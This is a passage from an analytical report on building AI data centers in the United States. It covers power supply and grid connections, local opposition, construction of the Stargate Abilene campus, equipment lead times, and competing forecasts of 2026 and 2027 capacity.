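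How long the plants will run is harder to predict. Fist and Datta worried that owners would abandon them early. A gas plant takes about 20 years to pay for itself, but AI chips last about four, and a company replacing its chips could move to a site with cheaper power. BloombergNEF worries instead that plants meant to be temporary will keep running after the grid connection arrives. Once a plant exists, its owner only has to compare the cost of running it with the price of other electricity. Cheap gas would keep the plants running, while cheap solar power with storage would make early abandonment more likely.

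CSIS and Epoch AI agree that developers care far more about getting power quickly than about its price, and that grid connections are a bottleneck. They differ mainly on how much sooner developers can get power by paying more. The evidence favors Epoch AI for projects of a few hundred megawatts, and is more mixed for the gigawatt campuses that companies now want. But Ontiveros and colleagues expect the United States to add 21 gigawatts of data centers in 2026 and 84 gigawatts in 2030, which is hard to reconcile with a firm limit on power. The explanation that fits best is Gillett's argument that America has the electricity but can't connect new plants and new users fast enough. Potter was right that power would delay projects and push them to new places, but "binding constraint" describes grid connections better than electricity itself.

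### Does the demand have to be constant?

Potter's case for firm power assumes that data centers can't reduce their demand when electricity is scarce. If they could, the existing grid would have room for many more of them, because utilities build it to meet peak demand, which lasts only a few hours a year. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that the grid could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut their annual electricity use by 0.25%, according to the newsletter Hyperdimensional. That is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year, or running at half power for 44.

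A developer who could connect a data center to the grid a year earlier by accepting 22 idle hours should do so. By Fist and Datta's own figures, those hours cost about $28 per GPU, while a year's delay costs $11,250. Yet they say AI data centers must run 24 hours a day because the chips are so expensive.

Spare capacity in the country's power plants doesn't help if the local line is full. To cut its demand, a company can pause a training run, but its customers expect answers at all hours, so it would have to move the work of answering them to another site or switch to batteries and backup generators. It would also have to cut demand gradually. When one data center suddenly disconnected from PJM's grid in 2026, lights flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago, 404 Media reported.

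Ostrovsky says data centers would already be doing this if it were easy. One reason they aren't may be that nobody pays them to. According to CSIS's *Power Access for AI*, markets can pay power plants to reduce output when there is too much electricity, but have no comparable way to pay large users to cut demand when there is too little. Regulators also increasingly assume that AI sites can't be flexible.

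Power plants already have a version of this choice. In Texas, a plant can usually connect before all the grid upgrades are finished if it agrees to switch off when lines are overloaded. Projects there get through the queue faster than anywhere else in the country. Other organized American grids offer this arrangement too, but 87% of requests, measured by capacity, are for the slower, guaranteed connection, because only that qualifies for extra payments. Data centers would probably respond to incentives as well. In 2025 Google signed contracts with two utilities, Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, to reduce its AI computing when their grids are strained. Potter is right about how data centers usually run, but they don't have to run that way every hour of the year.

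### Local opposition

Potter mentions local resistance only briefly, and his main examples are governments that were short of electricity. Singapore stopped approving new data centers from 2019 to 2022, Dublin has a moratorium on them until 2028, and a county in Northern Virginia rejected a data center for the first time. He expects lack of power and "rising NIMBYism" (residents' objections to building near their homes) to push projects toward smaller cities.

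Local opposition has since become a serious, separate limit. On 3 November 2026, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026). In a survey that summer, 61% of American adults opposed new data centers in their area. Goldman Sachs linked 76 of the 86 projects that developers canceled or significantly delayed between January and October 2026 to local opposition. That count may leave out projects waiting for a grid connection, so it doesn't prove that neighbors are a bigger obstacle than the grid. Lawsuits are also challenging moratoriums as unconstitutional, according to a headline in the newsletter Faster, Please!.

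Much of the anger is about electricity bills, but the evidence that data centers raise them is mixed. Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated that data centers raised wholesale prices in 2025 by nearly 20% in the southern Bay Area and almost 17% around Dallas. Wholesale electricity makes up 30 to 50% of a household bill, so a Bay Area household would pay roughly 6 to 10% more if suppliers passed on the full increase. But Ostrovsky cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study which found that average retail prices tended to be lower in states where demand grew. Between 2020 and 2025, prices often rose less in Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, which have many data centers, than in the country as a whole.

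Both findings can be right. A new customer can lower everyone's rates when a grid has spare capacity, because it helps pay for equipment that already exists. When capacity is short, the utility has to build more to serve that customer, and existing power becomes more expensive. PJM seems to be short of capacity. The cost of reserving enough power plants for its customers rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in its 2025 auction, although some observers blame PJM's flawed demand forecasts for part of the recent price increases.

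Feng and You also calculated that data centers paid only $3.12 billion (38%) of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs that their growth caused on four grids in 2025. Poorer and rural households bore the heaviest burden. Even the America First Policy Institute, a conservative group that wants more power plants, says in *Powering America’s Future with Affordable, Reliable Electricity* that data centers should pay for the infrastructure they need. The industry could afford to, since the unpaid $5.1 billion is about what Huang says a single 1-gigawatt data center loses by opening seven weeks late.

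## How long does construction take, and what delays it?

OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, is a useful example of the construction work that Potter leaves out, because its builders have described the job in detail and satellites have photographed it throughout. It is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion program by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to build AI data centers. *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* (Robb, 2025) reports that Lancium found the land and provides the power infrastructure. Crusoe constructs the buildings, Oracle owns the chips in them, and OpenAI uses the chips.

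### From empty land to eight buildings

A developer first needs land, permits and a source of power, and getting them can take longer than construction. It can take more than four years to go from buying land to delivering a data center, according to SemiAnalysis's *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). Abilene had a head start because Lancium's contractor began building a 200-megawatt substation there in May 2022 (Mortenson, *Abilene Data Center Development*), two years before crews cleared land for the AI buildings.

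Design began in March 2024, when about 25 architects, engineers and contractors met at Crusoe's San Francisco office. According to ENR's *Project Team Pushes Limits on Abilene Data Center Job*, engineers produced a first structural design within two weeks so the team could order steel, and they produced detailed models in under six weeks. Fabricated steel reached the site within the first three months.

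Land clearing started around 31 May 2024, based on the satellite images in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Crews laid the foundations, then put up the steel frame and the walls. Each of the first two buildings has 672 prefabricated wall panels in only four types, and crews hung 15 to 20 a day. They enclosed each building in under eight weeks, which let electricians and pipefitters start work indoors.

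The electrical and cooling work inside takes much longer than building the shell. Each building has four computer halls, and a hall takes about ten months from the start of work until the power is on. Building them one after another would take 40 months, so crews work in several at once, and each crew moves to another hall when it finishes its task. Prefabrication also saves time. Factory workers mount equipment and pipes on steel frames, and crews at the site set the frames down and connect them.

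Building 4 had a finished roof by 26 September 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that it didn't start operating until about 23 May 2026, eight months later. W.Media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas* reports that crews topped off the last building in November 2025. That building then needed roughly another year.

Meanwhile, other crews worked on the power supply. In late 2024 Mortenson enlarged the original substation, using a transformer from a nearby substation. Crusoe built a gas plant of about 360 megawatts between December 2024 and January 2026, according to Cleanview, which tracks energy projects. Work on a second, one-gigawatt substation began in spring 2025 and took about a year.

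The last steps overlap too. Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025, while Building 1 still needed interior work. Technicians then had to connect the racks to power, cooling and the network. Mortenson switched on the electrical system in stages so that crews could test each portion of the site. Epoch AI thinks three months was enough to get Building 1's 50,000 GPUs running.

| Buildings | Construction began | Operating | Months | Total IT power |
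|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 | 103 MW |
| 2 | May 2024 | December 2025 | 19 | 206 MW |
| 3 and 4 | March 2025 | May 2026 | 14 | 412 MW |
| 5 and 6 | March 2025 | September 2026 | 18 | 618 MW |
| 7 and 8 | March 2025 | November 2026 | 20 | 824 MW |

The operating dates are Epoch AI's estimates. The date for the last two buildings is the least certain, because Epoch AI extrapolated it from the pace of Building 3. The September 2026 figure has better support, because Oracle said that month that it had delivered six of the eight buildings (Kovar, 2026, *Oracle Turns Up The AI Heat With Cloud Infrastructure Boom, Agentic Apps*).

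In March 2025, Crusoe (2025) expected to energize the first two buildings by the middle of that year and complete the campus in mid-2026. Both phases ran a few months late. The builders had to replace some equipment, which threatened a 154-day delay, but 84 office staff helped rearrange the work to cut the delay to 28 days.

### How Abilene compares with other sites

Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to date when each large campus starts construction, first operates, and reaches 1 gigawatt of facility power. By default, it assumes that a site starts operating 150 days after its building gets a roof. If the cooling or power equipment isn't in place by then, Epoch AI waits for evidence that the equipment has been installed. Building 4 at Abilene took at least 239 days from roof to operation.

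Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from groundbreaking to 1 gigawatt. The one-year figure was xAI's projection for its Colossus 2 site. Abilene took 16 months to start operating and about 29 to pass 1 gigawatt. Its full 824 megawatts of IT power corresponds to 1.2 gigawatts of facility power, so six buildings use about 0.9 gigawatts and the seventh brings the total above 1 gigawatt.

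Oracle and OpenAI's next campuses may take longer. Five other Stargate sites of 1.2 to 2.2 gigawatts each began construction between mid-2025 and early 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) projects that all five will be complete in late 2028, about three years after they started.

xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis seems to be in another class, with its first 140 megawatts running in 122 days. But Knuhtsen and colleagues note that xAI retrofitted an existing warehouse, so it skipped the land clearing, foundations and shell. The fairer comparison is with the eight months that Building 4 at Abilene needed once it had a roof. By that measure xAI was about twice as fast, rather than four times. It also brought in its own gas turbines and didn't have to wait for a substation.

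Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists the largest current and planned campuses. All figures below are IT power as of November 2026.

| Campus | Operating now | Planned | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | Under 824 MW | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | Under 824 MW | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
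| Meta Hyperion | Under 824 MW | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| xAI Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,531 MW | 2027 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 824 MW | 2026 |

Facility power is usually 20 to 40% higher than these figures. About 80% of Epoch AI's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the three largest operating sites could easily be wrong. The date for New Mexico also looks optimistic. Knuhtsen and colleagues don't expect that campus to have any power until 2029, because its gas pipeline needs a full federal review and has no alternative route that avoids state land.

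In late 2025, Epoch AI put the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $30 billion goes to computers and the rest to buildings, electrical and cooling equipment, labor and land. The cost per gigawatt of facility power, which includes cooling, is closer to $30 billion. The $31.2 billion estimate for Abilene and the estimate in Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* for the buildings Microsoft is adding next door both work out to $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Epoch AI seems to apply a standard rate per megawatt, and neither estimate is evidence of what the companies paid.

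### Equipment that takes longer than the building

Some electrical equipment takes longer to arrive than a data center takes to build. In the next table, the 2025 averages come from Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025), and the 2026 figures from The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines*, Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying* and the consultancy RSM's *No end in sight*. A generator step-up transformer raises a power plant's voltage for transmission, so a data center needs one only if it has its own plant. The other transformers in the table serve substations.

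| Equipment | Average, mid-2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large power transformer | 128 weeks | 3 to 5 years for the biggest (The Next Web) |
| Generator step-up transformer | 143 weeks | Over 3 years (Business Report) |
| Switchgear | 44 weeks | Some suppliers booked through 2028 (The Next Web) |
| Generator | – | 72 to 96 weeks (RSM) |
| Smaller gas turbine | – | 18 to 36 months (RSM) |
| Large gas turbine | – | Up to 5 years (RSM) |

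Suppose a project takes 18 months from land clearing to completion and its step-up transformer takes 36 months to arrive. The developer has to order the transformer at least 18 months before clearing the land, and earlier still to leave time for installation and testing. At that stage the developer may not have a permit or a customer.

Long waits for transformers were a problem for Abilene's gigawatt substation. Mortenson switched on the first of its five main transformers on 19 December 2025. A 128-week wait would have required ordering that transformer by July 2023, eight months before the first design meeting. To avoid waiting, Mortenson installed three temporary transformers and replaced them when the permanent ones arrived. Large companies also reserve equipment before they need it. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that buyers of on-site power systems now commonly pay 10 to 15% in advance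 to hold a place in the queue, which puts developers with less capital at a disadvantage.

Manufacturers of transformers and turbines can't expand quickly to meet high demand because a factory takes two to three years to build. Hitachi Energy announced a large transformer plant in Virginia in September 2025 and expects to open it in 2028. Turbine makers are also wary of expanding because demand collapsed before the pandemic. They won't invest heavily unless they expect at least 20 years of steady orders, according to Seiple, Hertz-Shargel and Flowers in *Supply chain bottlenecks threaten US data centre power ambitions*. The United States gets about 10 gigawatts of turbines a year, while 14 utilities alone have committed to 64 gigawatts of new capacity. Siemens Energy is converting a turbine factory to make transformers, which are scarcer.

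New assembly lines don't help if parts are missing. Making transformers requires skilled workers and a special grade of steel, both in short supply. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that the bushings for a device that adjusts a transformer's voltage take three to five years to arrive, which can delay the whole transformer.

In POWER magazine's *Transformers in 2026*, transformer broker Patrick Tarver disputes that there is a shortage. He says he could deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the customer approved the drawings, and he thinks utilities wait longer because they buy only from familiar suppliers. Tarver profits when buyers look elsewhere, and his suppliers may not meet some buyers' technical standards. Still, he could be partly right, especially since some buyers order the same equipment from several manufacturers, which makes the queues look longer than they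 are. If delivery took 14 months, a developer with an 18-month project could order a transformer after clearing the land.

Buyers who look elsewhere often import. Wood Mackenzie estimated that the supply of power transformers would fall 30% short of American demand in 2025. Chinese manufacturers have filled some of the gap, although few American buyers admit it publicly. Knuhtsen and colleagues think xAI probably uses transformers or circuit breakers from the Chinese company Sieyuan. Tariffs make imported equipment more expensive, and they also raise costs for American factories, many of which import their steel, transformer cores and copper wire. Projects that rely on federal tax credits also face limits on Chinese-linked parts.

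### Finding the workers

About 2,800 people were working at Abilene in late July 2025, and the builders expected a peak of nearly 5,000. By November, 7,000 people were coming to the site every day, according to Crusoe. The electrical contractor Rosendin had more than 1,200 workers there, some from as far away as California and Maine, and told ENR that it hadn't struggled to fill its crews.

Electricians may still be scarce even though Abilene had full crews, because a rich project can outbid others. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that companies paid inflated wages there and housed workers on site. Prefabrication eases the problem by moving some of the skilled work to factories. Power plants may be harder to staff. Seiple and colleagues report that contractors able to build gas plants are taking bookings through 2031, and that the industry has asked 80-year-old nuclear technicians to return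 to work.

### Did half of the 2026 projects slip?

In early 2026, the data company Sightline Climate (2026) estimated that 30 to 50% of the data center capacity due that year wouldn't open by December. It counted at least 16 gigawatts across about 140 projects. Of that capacity, 5 gigawatts were under construction and the rest had only been announced, although such projects typically take 12 to 18 months to build. According to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed this year*, 26% of the 110 projects due in 2025 were also late.

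The estimate was global and mostly concerned delays. In April, Bloomberg used Sightline's data for an article on the United States, where about 12 gigawatts were due. Other outlets then reported that half of American data centers faced delay or cancellation. But in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), a Sightline analyst said 2026 was on track to beat the record set in 2025, when nearly 6 gigawatts opened.

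Knuhtsen and colleagues replied that Sightline's list was too short and contained too many speculative projects. They wrote that two hyperscalers alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction for their own use. SemiAnalysis checks each site against local filings and satellite images and leaves out projects it thinks are unlikely to happen. One example is Data City, a 5-gigawatt campus in Texas. Its first 300 megawatts were supposed to open in 2026, but satellite images show no work there. Over six months, SemiAnalysis had changed its 2026 forecast by only about 1% for data centers that hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5% for those that other companies build and lease out.

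A stable forecast can still be wrong, and outsiders can't check most of SemiAnalysis's data because the firm sells it. But Sightline's own numbers suggest that it missed some construction. If 50 to 70% of the 16 gigawatts opened on time, that would be 8 to 11 gigawatts. At least 3 of those would have to come from projects that hadn't visibly started by February and would have ten months to finish. Knuhtsen and colleagues think Sightline probably tracks only large, publicly announced projects, so the two firms were counting different projects.

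Both agree that delays are common. In *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026), Goldman Sachs expected only 50 to 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next year or two to open on time. Inexperienced developers are especially likely to overpromise. In New Jersey, DataOne planned to deliver 50 megawatts to the cloud company Nebius in about four months. The shell went up quickly, but suppliers were late and the cooling and electrical work was slow. SemiAnalysis estimates that the project took 10 to 11 months, which is still very fast.

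There is no final count for 2026 yet, but some earlier predictions can be checked. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five American campuses to pass 1 gigawatt of facility power by July 2026. According to its November 2026 figures, New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene had done so, Abilene about four months late. Microsoft's Fayetteville campus and Meta's Prometheus each had less IT power than Abilene's 824 megawatts. With the 20% overhead that Epoch AI usually assumes for hyperscalers, each would have less than 989 megawatts of facility power, so by that measure neither had reached 1 gigawatt.

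Sources can disagree about when a building was completed. SynMax reports that the research firm IIR Energy recorded Abilene's first two buildings, listed at 240 megawatts, as coming online on 31 July 2025. Crusoe announced that they went live on 30 September. Epoch AI, which counts 206 megawatts because it leaves out cooling, thinks the second building wasn't fully operational until late December.

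The forecasts for 2027 differ for similar reasons. IIR expects about 37 gigawatts to open in the United States that year. SynMax, which analyzes satellite images and counts a building only once crews have cleared its land, expects a total in the low 20s. According to Business Report, crews had not begun clearing land for about 20 of IIR's 37 gigawatts by 4 August 2026. The median project takes 18 months from land clearing to opening, so a project that started clearing the next day would open in February 2028 at that pace. SynMax's forecast already assumes that a few gigawatts will be built faster than the median.

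Sightline's count for 2027 is lower still. CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026) reports that 6.3 of the 21.5 gigawatts announced were under construction in April. Some projects broke ground over the summer, but four months is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 6.3 gigawatts and the 17 on IIR's list that had cleared land by August. SynMax's count is the better guide to 2027 because it depends on visible work rather than announcements. It also suggests that most of the capacity that misses 2027 will be late because developers started too late, rather than because construction was slow.
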